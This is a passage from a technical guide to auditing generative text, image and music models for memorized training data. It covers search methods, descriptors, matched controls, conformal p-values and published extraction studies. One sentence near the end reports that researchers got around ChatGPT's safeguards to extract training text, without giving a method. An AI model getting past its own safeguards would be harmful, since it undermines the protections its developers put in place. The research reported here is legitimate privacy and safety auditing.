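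The two measures can give very different results on short texts. Replacing one word in the middle of a 20-word sentence leaves an edit similarity of 0.95. But it changes five of the 16 five-word sequences, so the Jaccard index falls to 11/21, or 0.52, and with these settings MinHash has about one chance in a thousand of finding the pair. The same change in a 1,000-word document would leave the index at 0.99. MinHash also compares whole documents, so a one-paragraph output has a very low index with the long article it came from. An auditor who uses MinHash on outputs should first cut the training documents into passages about as long as the outputs, and should choose looser settings for short outputs.

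Exact search misses many near-duplicates on the web. Of the documents that Lee and colleagues removed as near-duplicates from C4, a large collection of web pages, 23% did not share an exact 50-token string with any other document. Many pages of this kind come from templates. For example, two flight advertisements were identical except that one offered flights from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik.

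A newer method, *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026), searches directly for similar wording. It combines a suffix array with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words of similar meaning. For the query "olympics gold medal", the program lists words close to "olympics" and discards those that don't occur in the collection. It extends the rest with words close to "gold", discards the phrases that don't occur, and does the same for "medal". Discarding at every step keeps the number of candidates manageable. The method also allows for inserted and deleted words, and penalizes a missing "the" less than a missing "gold". With a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.3 seconds. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes, and most of the test queries were no more than ten tokens long, so an auditor has to search for a longer output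 in pieces.

Yoneda and colleagues searched a collection of training data for test questions. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and soft search flagged another 36. The team read those 36 and judged 29 to be real cases. In 18 of them, the wording was almost the same, with small changes such as an added comma. In the other 11, the numbers in a problem were different. A teacher would probably count a math problem with new numbers as a leaked exam question, but someone looking for copies of her own text might not count it as a copy. Soft search also can't match "U.S." with "United States", because it compares single words.

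All of these methods miss thorough paraphrases and translations, which share hardly any words with the original. An auditor can search by descriptors of whole passages instead, but this mostly finds texts on the same topic and is not very sensitive to word order, so a person has to read the results to check for matches. An audit can leave paraphrases out if it defines memorization as a near-exact copy, as Cooper and Grimmelmann do. A novelist who suspects that a model retells her plots in other words will need a different test.

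### Comparing pictures

The simplest way to compare two pictures of the same size is pixel by pixel. The program takes the difference between the two at each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. The result is the distance between the pictures, which is 1 for an all-black picture and an all-white one.

Plain backgrounds can make unrelated pictures look like copies. Suppose one photograph shows a kettle on a white background and another shows a shoe. Each object covers the same 4% of the frame, and within that area the pictures differ by 0.5. The distance between the pictures is √(0.04 × 0.5²) = 0.1, which is much smaller than the distance between Stable Diffusion's picture of Barack Obama and any training image. One remedy is to cut both pictures into tiles and use the largest distance between corresponding tiles. With 16 tiles, if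 the area the objects cover fits inside one tile, it fills 64% of that tile, and the distance rises to √(0.64 × 0.5²) = 0.4.

Pixel distance can also miss real copies. A cropped or mirrored picture is still recognizable, but its pixels no longer line up with the original's.

Descriptors are meant to solve this problem, but not all of them do. CLIP, a widely used model, was trained on pictures paired with captions, so its descriptors mostly reflect what a picture shows. SSCD was trained to recognize a picture after heavy editing. Somepalli and colleagues compared ten descriptors before they searched for copies in Stable Diffusion's output. There was no suitable test collection, so they made altered copies and measured how high each descriptor ranked the originals. A score of 100 means the correct pictures always came first.

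| What the two pictures share | SSCD | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the picture; a generator redrew the rest | 99.9 | 47.5 |
| One square patch; a generator redrew the rest | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| A square patch pasted into another picture | 89.8 | 59.5 |
| An object or background, altered and pasted into another picture | 67.0 | 20.4 |
| The same Paris landmark in different photographs | 45.8 | 68.9 |

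SSCD was far better at finding copied material, while CLIP was better at recognizing a landmark in a new photograph. An audit that relied on CLIP would therefore tend to return pictures of the same subject and could rank a partial copy below them. SSCD will also miss some copies, since its weakest result on altered copies came from objects that the team had flipped, blurred, recolored or resized before pasting them in.

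A single descriptor for the whole picture also works poorly when a generated scene combines, say, a car from one training photograph with a tree from another. An ideal descriptor would place the scene very close to both photographs, but then the photographs would also have to be close to each other, although they have nothing in common. Somepalli and colleagues therefore also divided descriptors into chunks, compared the chunks separately and kept the best score. This finds the car and the tree, though the team noticed that the results depended more on meaning and less on an exact visual match.

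Comparing 10,000 outputs with two billion training pictures takes 20 trillion comparisons, so large searches often use approximate nearest-neighbor search. One common type sorts the training pictures' descriptors into clusters in advance and compares each output only with the pictures in the few nearest clusters. It misses the true source if that picture lies just inside a cluster it didn't search. Searching more clusters finds more of the sources but takes longer. Many systems also compress the stored descriptors, which can change the ranking of close candidates. An auditor can measure the loss by running a full comparison for a few hundred outputs and counting how many of the true nearest pictures the faster search returned.

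The auditor still has to decide what kind of copy a match is, and there are at least three:

- A copy of the pixels reproduces one particular picture, apart from noise, compression or cropping. Stable Diffusion's version of the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz is an example.
- A copy of the layout puts equivalent objects in the same places but draws them differently. Somepalli and colleagues found outputs like this, in which the objects corresponded to those in a training picture without being identical to them. Pixel distance will usually miss such a copy, and SSCD may do so too.
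- A copy of a template reproduces a part that many training pictures share. If a shop advertises hundreds of posters above the same sofa, a model may reproduce the sofa and the wall exactly while inventing the poster.

Sometimes a generated picture copies only a template, such as the layout shared by many advertisements that show different posters. The search then returns one advertisement as the nearest picture. This result is easy to misread, because the other advertisements match equally well and the model has not copied the artist whose poster appears in that one. Looking at the 20 nearest pictures instead of only the first usually reveals the template. The auditor can then mask the shared part and check whether the rest of the generated picture contains anything specific to one training picture.

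### How the descriptor can decide a music audit

In music, a search can find dozens of copies with one descriptor and almost none with another. Kim, Kim and colleagues audited their own music generator, MixAudio, in October 2026 (*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, 2026). MixAudio produces stems, the separate instrument parts of a track. The user supplies a short recording that sets the sound of each part, and can add existing parts of the track for the new one to fit.

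The team searched the training set for matches to 994 generated stems, using four descriptors. Two of them, the team's own musicDNA and the published model CLEWS, recognize different versions of the same piece. The other two, CLAP and MERT, are general audio descriptors. For each descriptor, the team set the cut-off to flag 5% of the stems made from recordings the generative model had not trained on. Three listeners then compared every flagged stem with its supposed source, without knowing which descriptor had flagged it. They confirmed 32 of the 171 flagged stems as copies.

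| Descriptor | Stems flagged | Confirmed copies among them |
|---|---|---|
| musicDNA | 59 | 29 |
| CLEWS | 60 | 22 |
| CLAP | 56 | 1 |

CLAP flagged 56 stems, only one of which was a copy of the recording it was matched with. Most of MERT's matches were also unrelated. General descriptors respond strongly to timbre, the characteristic sound of an instrument, so two unrelated parts played on similar guitars can score as high as a real copy. Tests based on the digital codes in which MixAudio stores sound did no better. One, modeled on the audit of an earlier generator called MusicGen, flagged four stems, all unrelated to their matches. Even musicDNA was wrong about half the time, so the team had to check the matches by listening to them.

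The 32 copies are weak evidence that MixAudio had memorized its training data. In 31 cases, the catalog contained the same recording twice, and the generator had received an excerpt from one of the two as its prompt and produced output that matched the other. Listening can't establish whether the model was following its prompt or reproducing something it had memorized, but the team counted these cases as memorization. The uncertainty matters little for comparing descriptors, because the outputs did match training recordings and a good search should have found them.

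The remaining copy is more convincing. When the team regenerated the stem with the accompanying parts from eight different random starts, it matched the training recording every time, but it never matched without those parts.

The comparison calls for caution because the listeners were co-authors on the paper and one of the descriptors was their own product. They also heard only flagged stems, so a copy that all four descriptors missed was never counted. musicDNA's 29 out of 32 therefore probably overestimates the share of all copies that it finds. Still, the gap between 29 and 1 is too large for these problems to explain easily.

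This result casts doubt on an earlier audit that relied on CLAP. In *Stable Audio Open*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024) trained a generator of sounds and music on 486,492 openly licensed recordings. They used CLAP to search the training set for repeated recordings, which models are more likely to memorize, and found 4,549. They then generated audio from the descriptions of these recordings and, separately, from 11,000 random training descriptions. They used CLAP again to pick the 50 outputs closest to the training data and listened to them. They found no copies, only close resemblances between simple sounds such as a storm or a steady 1,000 Hz tone.

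Evans and colleagues published their most interesting candidates so that others could listen, which is good practice. But they listened only to the 50 outputs that CLAP ranked highest, less than half a percent of the 11,000, so they would have missed a copied melody ranked 200th. CLAP's failure on MixAudio may not fully apply here, because most of the recordings in Stable Audio Open's training set are sound effects and single notes, not instrument parts from songs. The audit makes it unlikely that the model often produces obvious copies of whole recordings, but it supports no strong conclusion about copied melodies.

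Kim and colleagues reviewed six earlier audits of music generators and found that only three, including the one of Stable Audio Open, had searched the training set. The other three gave the model the start of a recording and compared the output only with the rest of that recording.

### When the training set is closed

Early auditors who used the web as a substitute for a secret training set typed suspicious outputs into Google by hand. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated the check. They joined four open collections, the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma, into nine terabytes of text. The suffix array they built to search this text took up 45 terabytes, so they split it into 32 parts and loaded them into memory one at a time. Building it and running every search for the study took three weeks on one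 large machine.

A long match in such a collection is good evidence of copying. If a model outputs 50 or more consecutive tokens of a web page, and the text isn't something like a list of numbers, coincidence is very unlikely. The match doesn't show which copy the model trained on, since the same text may appear on other sites. Short matches are much weaker evidence because they may be stock phrases, like some of the 50-character strings that Aerni and colleagues found.

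When a search uses a substitute for the real training set, finding no match is weak evidence that a passage wasn't copied, however long the passage is. If the substitute contains half of the text the model trained on, the search has an even chance of missing an exact copy, and an outsider usually can't find out whether the true share is half or a tenth. The substitute may lack private emails, licensed archives and scanned books altogether, and it certainly lacks anything published after it was compiled.

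The search also probably misses rare text more often than common text. Nasr and colleagues point out that models are most likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data, and such text is also likely to appear at least once in a large web collection. This is reassuring for an estimate of how much a model copies overall, but not for the owner of a rare document who wants to know whether a model has copied it.

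Gaps in the substitute collection can also distort comparisons between models. In a billion tokens of output from each model, Nasr and colleagues found 13 times as many distinct 50-token copies from Mistral 7B as from Falcon 7B, which is the same size. Mistral could have memorized more, or the collection could have contained more of its training data. They thought the difference was too large for the second explanation alone. Their view is supported by the fact that the collection includes RefinedWeb, which is part of Falcon's training data.

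### Testing the search with planted copies

Since every method misses something, an auditor should find out how much before reporting that a model produced few copies or none. The most direct test is to give the search some copies whose sources the auditor already knows:

1. Draw a random sample of training items of the kind that the audit is about, such as news articles or portraits.
2. Make several altered versions of each, and record what changed and by how much. For text, the changes might be a wrong year, a replaced word in every 20, new line breaks or a translation. For pictures they might be cropping, mirroring, compression or a new background, and for music a change of key or instrument.
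3. Mix the altered versions with the real outputs and run everything through the same search with the same cut-offs.
4. For each kind of change, count how often the search returns the original or a near-duplicate of it.

The search's detection rate should be reported separately for each type of change to the planted copies. If a search finds every compressed picture and no mirrored ones, the average of the two rates is 50%, which describes neither type. If the search finds 180 of 200 planted copies with a particular change, the estimated detection rate for that change is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 85% to 93%.

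SimpleTrace made no errors on Dolma 3, but its 80 queries there came from only 20 documents. If queries from the same document tend to succeed or fail together, a perfect score is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%.

When the search misses the original of a planted copy, the auditor can find the cause by comparing the copy with every image in the index. If the original ranks first, the approximate search needs to cover more clusters. If it ranks low, the problem is the descriptor. The test should use the complete index, because an original that ranks first among 12 million pictures may rank much lower among two billion.

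An auditor can use the share of planted copies found to correct the audit's count only if the model alters its copies in much the same way as the auditor did. Under that assumption, if the search finds 80% of planted copies and 40 confirmed copies among the outputs, the true number would be about 50. But a generator may redraw a face slightly or combine two photographs, changes that mirroring and compression don't imitate well. Altering the planted copies in ways seen in confirmed matches helps, but the search was already able to find copies altered in those ways.

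The auditor also can't use planted copies to measure how much of a closed training set a substitute contains, because they have to come from the substitute itself. The auditor can partly check this by searching the substitute for documents that the developer is known to have used, perhaps from a technical report or court records. If 30 of 100 are missing, the search would have missed any copies of those 30, however well it handles altered text. The missing share could be much higher among undisclosed documents.

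## Deciding which matches show memorization

Even a perfect search returns matches that are not evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper et al.) describes a deliberately extreme test of this, in which OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model, was given the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia articles and asked to repeat them word for word. The model repeated 70.1% of 3,000 openings from articles in its training set and 70.6% of 3,000 openings from articles published after its training data ends. Since it can't have memorized the later articles, it was copying from the prompt, and the 70.1% is not evidence of memorization.

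A prompt can also supply the answer in a less obvious way. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a quotation as memorized if some prompt shorter than the quotation makes the model produce it. A program searches for such a prompt, which usually looks like gibberish. Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly relaxed version of this test on Llama 2 13B. The search found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained, and that prompt contained several of Brunson's words.

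Schwarzschild and colleagues looked for false positives and found none. But they ran these checks on one family of models, using random tokens and recent news sentences, and then used other models to draw their main conclusions about famous quotations. The checks couldn't measure how often the method succeeds with a catchy quotation that wasn't in the model's training data.

Some text is predictable. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that models completed word for word even after the experimenters had filtered them out of the training data. They include the alphabet, a list of American presidents with their terms of office, and a list of December dates, which the model continued day by day up to Christmas. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers repeating the experiment looked for training passages that a small OLMo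 model could complete exactly. Many of those they found were software licenses and other boilerplate.

Cooper and colleagues object to treating such cases as evidence that extraction is an unreliable test of memorization. They argue that the experimenters didn't remove near-duplicates, so a model may have memorized a slightly different copy of the same passage. That explains quotations from the U.S. Constitution well, which also appear among the completed passages, but it is less convincing for lists of dates, which a model can continue without having seen any particular list. In either case, an auditor needs to know how often the same test succeeds on comparable text that the model has never seen.

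### Matched controls and the conformal test

Cooper and colleagues choose controls in the same way as the items under test. If the items are passages from Wikipedia articles in the training set, the controls are passages of the same length and format from articles written later. The auditor then tests both groups with the same model, kind of prompt, token-selection rule and scoring. Anything that raises scores for reasons other than memorization should raise the controls' scores too. For example, when the prompt asks the model to repeat a text, the controls score as high as the training items, and the auditor reports no memorization.

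The score can be any number that is higher when the model reproduces an item more easily, such as the probability of the suffix given the prefix. For each item, the auditor calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of controls. This is a conformal p-value, which depends only on how the item ranks among the controls. With 99 controls, an item that outscores all of them has a p-value of 1/100, or 0.01. If four controls score at least as high, it is 5/100, or 0.05, and if 30 do, it is 0.31. To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, the auditor reports only items with a p-value of 0.05 or less, which are the items that score above the fifth-highest control.

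The calculation works because a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five, whatever the distribution of the scores. An item that ties with a control is ranked below it, so ties can only make false positives rarer. The auditor has to set the procedure and the target rate before looking at any scores.

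With 99 controls, no item can get a p-value below 0.01, however extreme its score. An auditor who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn, and any one set of 99 may happen to contain unusually predictable or unpredictable passages. If the auditor draws the controls independently, the threshold's true false-positive rate will be between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of such sets. Cooper and colleagues do the same calculation for 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, and get a range from 0.03% to 0.2%. This range is no narrower in relative terms, because both thresholds are the fifth-highest control score. Extra controls narrow the relative range only if the auditor keeps the same target, so that more controls score above the threshold.

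As with any failed search, a high p-value doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized the item.

### The Wikipedia test

To see how much controls matter, Cooper and colleagues tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated January 2021 to December 2023, all in its training set. The controls were 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024. Each prompt was a 50-token prefix, which the model continued by greedy decoding.

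| Suffix length | Members reproduced | False-positive floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 points |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70 points |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the test would flag passages the model has never seen. It is slightly higher than the share of controls the model reproduced, because the formula adds one to the count. The model reproduced one 50-token control, so the floor is 2/5,001, or 0.04%.

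The last column is the calibrated memorization rate, which is the share of members that pass the test minus the test's false-positive rate. For 10-token suffixes, the false-positive rate is about a quarter of the members' pass rate. An experimenter who tested only training passages would have counted all 7.54% as memorized. The calibrated rate describes the group as a whole, so it doesn't show which matching passages the model had memorized.

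Matches at still shorter lengths provide almost no evidence of memorization. When the suffix was a single token, the model got it right for 65% of the members and 58% of the controls.

Greedy decoding shows only whether a suffix matches, so the auditor can't choose the false-positive rate. Scoring each suffix by its probability makes this possible. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix must have a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the continuations of some new articles. A 50-token suffix needs a probability of only about 0.000009. Short suffixes produce many more greedy matches, but their calibrated memorization rate was lower, at 1.06% compared with 2.64% for long suffixes.

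These results support the common 50-token threshold for encyclopedia text. They don't show that it is safe for software licenses or website templates, where a model might complete 50 tokens of a new document that follows the usual wording. An auditor would have to test licenses and templates from outside the training set as controls.

Matched controls also allow fairer comparisons between models. A larger model tends to predict all text better, including text it hasn't seen, so a higher raw rate doesn't necessarily mean more memorization. Cooper and colleagues compared OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, sampling from the full range of tokens. At a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the calibrated rates were 2.74%, 3.68% and 3.70%, so the two larger models were almost equal. At a target of 10%, the largest model had a clearly higher rate than the middle one, 23.22% against 19.82%.

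### When the controls are unsuitable

The guarantee holds only if the controls are non-members. A recent date doesn't ensure this, because new Wikipedia articles can reuse old text. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 controls, including the only 50-token control that greedy decoding had reproduced. Ten of the 12 were among the highest-scoring controls. At the strictest setting, where an item has to score higher than every control, removing the 12 raised the calibrated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

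New books used as controls can also contain older text. To test *The Hunger Games*, the team used a later novel by the same author, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, as the control, but that novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven". In a test of a whole book, the highest-scoring passage in the control sets the threshold, so one famous line can make the test almost impossible to pass. The team removed a passage from the control only if it could trace the text to an earlier source, and a person checked every removal. Without this restriction, an auditor could delete high-scoring passages merely because they looked suspicious, which would lower the threshold and could produce false evidence of memorization.

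Contaminated controls make an audit too cautious, but poorly matched controls can produce false claims of memorization. The threshold is too low if the controls are harder to predict than the tested items would be without memorization, as when an audit tests formulaic court opinions against passages from new novels. The Wikipedia test may have a milder form of this problem, since articles from 2024 are more likely to cover events and people absent from the training data. This could account for some of the gap between members and controls, particularly for 10-token suffixes.

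Some works have no closely comparable control text. Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of every large language model, and Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so there will be no new ones to use as controls. Cooper and colleagues suggest using other mysteries from outside the training set, or a wide range of English prose, and stating clearly what the controls were. The result then supports a weaker claim, that the model predicts the story much better than it predicts other mysteries. Part of the difference could come from Doyle's style, which many later writers have imitated. To be more cautious, an auditor can calculate thresholds from several control books and apply the strictest one to every work.

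### The swap test for a whole model

With image generators, an auditor may first want to know whether a model copies its training images at all. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, proposed comparing the model's outputs with held-out images, which come from the same source as the training images but played no part in training:

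1. Measure the distance from each output to the nearest training image.
2. Do the same for each held-out image.
3. Compare every output with every held-out image, and count how often the output has the larger distance.

If the outputs follow the same distribution as real images, the output should have the larger distance about half the time. A much lower rate suggests copying. The test converts the count into a score that should be near zero for a perfect model, strongly negative for one that copies, and strongly positive for one whose outputs are unlike the training data.

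Copying in one part of the data can cancel out poor outputs in another, so Meehan and colleagues also sort the images into clusters and test each one separately. For a generator of handwritten digits, the score was −8.54 in one cluster and +3.30 in another. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that this method still misses copying confined to small or oddly shaped regions that the clustering doesn't separate.

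A more basic problem, which Majhi and Bagchi (2026) identify in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, is that a model can fail this test without ever having seen the training images. For example, if a generator draws only bland, average faces, each output resembles many real faces, often more closely than real faces resemble each other. Its outputs will therefore also be unusually close to the training images. In a simple simulation, they drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional bell curve. A model that never saw the training points drew its outputs from a narrower one. The data-copying score was −9.8, which looks like overwhelming evidence of copying.

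Their alternative, the swap test, asks whether the outputs resemble the training images more than the held-out ones:

1. Take a set of training images and an equal number of held-out images.
2. Calculate a score for how much more the outputs resemble the training images than the held-out images.
3. Mix the two sets of real images, divide them at random into two new groups of the same size, and label one "training" and the other "held-out". Calculate the score again.
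4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 199. The p-value is one plus the number of random divisions that score at least as high as the real one, divided by 200.

If the particular training images had no influence on the outputs, the real training and held-out labels should look like randomly assigned ones. A bland face is as close to the held-out images as to the training images, so it has no effect on the result. In the simulation, the p-value was 0.91 for the model with the narrower bell curve and 0.0005 for another model that copied a fifth of its outputs from the training set.

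The auditor still has to choose a score. One option is the share of outputs whose nearest real image is a training image. Another is the number of outputs that are near-duplicates of training images minus the number that are near-duplicates of held-out images. Majhi and Bagchi set the cutoff for a near-duplicate at a quarter of the typical distance between a real image and its nearest neighbor. They recommend a variant of the second score that adds up the results over all distances below the cutoff and counts each copied image only once.

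They applied this variant to small diffusion models trained on different numbers of images from CIFAR-10, drawing 500 outputs from each.

| Training images | Outputs that were copies | Different images copied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

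Copying nearly disappeared as the training set grew from 500 to 1,000 images. For the two largest training sets, the search covered only 2,000 of the training images, so it could have missed copies of the others. Training length also matters. A model trained on 1,000 images for three times as long produced 24 copies, with a p-value of 0.055, so a test at the 5% level would have narrowly missed the copying.

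The researchers tested 29 generators, including variational autoencoders and adversarial networks. In four of these, at least a fifth of the outputs were copies. Another 24 models produced at most six copies each. The remaining model produced 24 copies, and the researchers set it aside as a borderline case. Every method detected the four models that copied most, but the methods differed greatly on the 24 models that copied little or nothing.

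| Method | Models flagged out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Data-copying test as originally published | 10 |
| Data-copying score in a swap test | 5 |
| Share of outputs nearest to a training image, in a swap test | 7 |
| Near-duplicate count in a swap test | 0 |
| Recommended variant in a swap test | 1 |

A 5% test should flag about one of 24 such models by chance. The nearest-image score flagged seven, and these are not all mistakes, since a model's outputs can be closer to its training images than to held-out ones without copying any of them. For one adversarial network trained on only 50 images, this was true of 83.6% of the outputs, but none was a near-duplicate. The swap test can therefore show that a model depends on its particular training images, but whether this amounts to copying depends on the score.

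The comparison somewhat favors the near-duplicate scores, because the researchers used the same cutoff to decide which outputs really were copies. In another test, they planted copies among the outputs of a model that made none. Both near-duplicate scores detected ten copies among 500 outputs every time, but the nearest-image score needed about 50 copies.

The p-value is exact only if images were split at random between the training set and a held-out set. A developer can easily arrange this before training. Stable Diffusion has no such held-out set, so Majhi and Bagchi compared memorized images with other training images that the model had apparently not memorized. To check whether the two groups were comparable, they generated pictures from unrelated captions, which should have favored neither group. Most scores showed no difference between the groups, but the data-copying score showed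 one, even in a swap test. The swap test's result for Stable Diffusion therefore assumes that the groups are comparable, which may be false.

### Reporting a list of copied items

The owner of a picture collection usually wants to know which pictures a model has memorized. When an audit tests thousands of pictures, even a low false-positive rate can produce many false matches. Suppose a model has memorized 100 of 10,000 pictures, and the audit detects all 100 with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will also flag about 99 of the other 9,900, so about half the pictures it reports will be wrong.

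The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false-discovery rate instead. To keep it at 5%, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k / (number of items). The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and reports that item and all the items before it.

Because all the items share one set of controls, their p-values are not independent. If the controls happen to have unusually low scores, every item looks more suspicious. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) prove in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence. The guarantee again holds on average over possible sets of controls.

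An auditor could set a stricter standard, such as at most a 5% chance of even one wrong entry. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of items. With 5,000 controls, this works for at most 250 items. Cooper and colleagues calculate that limiting the chance of any error to 0.1% across their 5,000 Wikipedia passages would take about five million controls.

Majhi and Bagchi used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to audit Stable Diffusion 1.4 one picture at a time. They took their candidates from MemBench, a collection of prompts that make the model reproduce training pictures. MemBench's creators had confirmed the reproductions by reverse image search. The original pictures for 61 candidates were still online. For each of these, Majhi and Bagchi generated pictures from its trigger prompts, typically about 21, and used SSCD to measure how similar each output was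 to the original. The candidate's score was the median similarity.

The controls were 300 other pictures, with 12 outputs for each caption. Unlike the controls in the Wikipedia test, they were training images that the model had apparently not memorized, because this audit tests whether the model reproduces a picture, not whether the picture was in the training set.

The audit certified 36 of the 61 pictures at a 5% false-discovery rate. On average, at most 5% of the pictures on such a list should be wrong, or about two out of 36, but the guarantee doesn't cover any particular picture. As a check, the researchers treated 61 randomly chosen controls as candidates and audited them against the other 239. They repeated this 20,000 times, and the audit certified a control 0.01% of the time.

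The number of controls limited the result. In an earlier run with only 61 controls, the smallest possible p-value was 1/62 (0.016). The Benjamini–Hochberg limit first reaches this value at position 20, so the audit could certify pictures only if at least 20 tied for the best score. Thirty-two did, and the audit certified them. With 300 controls, it certified four more. Generating more outputs per picture helped much less. On this benchmark, two outputs per picture were enough to certify about 37 pictures on average, and one was enough for about 31.

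### Two comparisons that go wrong

The right test for memorization is whether the outputs for a caption resemble its picture more closely than outputs for other captions resemble theirs. In this audit, the typical similarity for those other pairs was only 0.052. Majhi and Bagchi tried a seemingly simpler test, checking whether the outputs for a caption resembled its picture more than they resembled random pictures. It produced 596 false discoveries on 2,365 control pictures because captions describe their pictures. If a caption mentions a red kettle on a wooden table, the output will probably look more like the original photograph than like a random beach or portrait, even if the model never memorized that photograph.

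A shortcut in generating the controls causes a less obvious error. Suppose a candidate has 21 outputs. The auditor generates one output for each of many control captions, instead of 21 for each, then draws 21 of their scores at random and takes the median. Repeating the draw gives as many control medians as the auditor wants with very little extra computation.

Some captions describe a picture so precisely that all their outputs resemble it, while others are so vague that none do. Mixing captions averages out these differences, so the medians cluster too tightly around a middle value. In this audit, their standard deviation was 0.016, compared with 0.050 when each median came from a single caption. This made ordinary variation among the candidates look unusual, and the audit certified 47 pictures instead of 36. Some of the extra 11 may well be copies, but this comparison can't establish that,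 because its stated error rate is wrong.

### Typical and occasional copying

The median similarity of a prompt's outputs reveals copying only if about half or more of them are copies. If a prompt produces a copy 7% of the time, the median will hardly change, but a set of 12 outputs has about a 58% chance of including at least one copy, which the maximum similarity would reveal.

MemBench's own rule uses the maximum similarity, counting a picture as memorized if any output scores above 0.5. It flags 39 of the 61 pictures. Nine of those are not among the 36 that the median audit certified, and typically only about 7% of the outputs for these nine passed 0.5. The rule has no known error rate, and drawing more outputs makes it more likely that one will pass by chance.

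Majhi and Bagchi solved both problems by using 12 outputs for every candidate and every control and comparing their maximums. This certified 46 pictures on average, compared with 35 when they used the median of the same number of outputs. The additional pictures included most of the nine, which suggests that the model occasionally copies them. The median is the better choice for finding out whether a prompt usually produces a copy, while the maximum is more useful to a photographer who objects to any copy and to anyone checking whether a defense has stopped copying completely. Both versions of the audit compare outputs only with the caption's own picture, so neither is suited to finding copied templates.

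The same principle applies when an auditor checks one output repeatedly. In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) try to detect a copy while the model is still removing noise, so that a service could stop before the picture is finished. Their program checks for signs of memorization at each of 18 steps, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. Dividing a 5% error allowance among the steps requires at least 359 control runs. Setting one threshold from the highest score in each control run requires only 19. Both methods detected more than 99% of the copies. With one of the two signals tested, dividing the allowance gave a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, while the highest-score method used the full 5% and raised the alarm earlier. The experiment covered a single small model and left out borderline cases, so these detection rates are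 probably too optimistic for a commercial generator. But the highest-score method also works for an auditor who tries ten prompts on each item and keeps the best score, provided the auditor does the same for each control, with prompts chosen in the same way.

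## What audits of language models have found

Researchers extracted training text from language models several years before anyone had a calibrated test for memorization. Most later audits follow the early audits' methods, but the early counts are easy to misread.

### From 600 copies to 30 million

The original study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), audited GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. Many people then believed that such models memorized very little. A model that memorizes its training data usually predicts it much better than new text, and GPT-2's average error was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text. The team suspected that GPT-2 had still memorized individual passages, despite the small average difference.

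"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021) generated text from GPT-2 in three ways and used six scores to pick out suspicious passages, such as those to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than another language model did. The researchers took 100 passages from each of the 18 combinations of method and score and checked them with OpenAI's help. More than 600 of the 1,800 were verbatim copies of training text. One contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number.

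About a third of the passages the team kept were copies. That share measures how well the scores identified copied text, not how often GPT-2 copied, because the team had discarded all but the most suspicious passages. The number of copies is also a poor measure of how much GPT-2 had memorized. If each copy was 1,000 characters long, 600 of them would make up about 0.0015% of the training set.

Some of the text that GPT-2 copied appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 could still have seen that text many times before memorizing it, because a string can occur repeatedly in one document and OpenAI went through the whole training set about 12 times.

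Later audits sampled far more text. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of several open models, including a version of GPT-Neo with 6 billion weights. That model's output contained 591,475 distinct 50-token sequences from its training set. From this sample, the team extrapolated that more sampling would find at least 3.6 million. They then generated 500 times as much text and found more than 30 million, which is more than eight times their lower bound.

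The same team got around ChatGPT's safeguards and extracted training text, using prompts unrelated to that text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest verbatim string was slightly over 4,000 characters. The usual extraction test rarely works on chatbots because they tend to reply to a prefix instead of continuing it. The ChatGPT result showed that a chatbot can have memorized a lot even when this test extracts little.

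### Model size, repetition and prompt length

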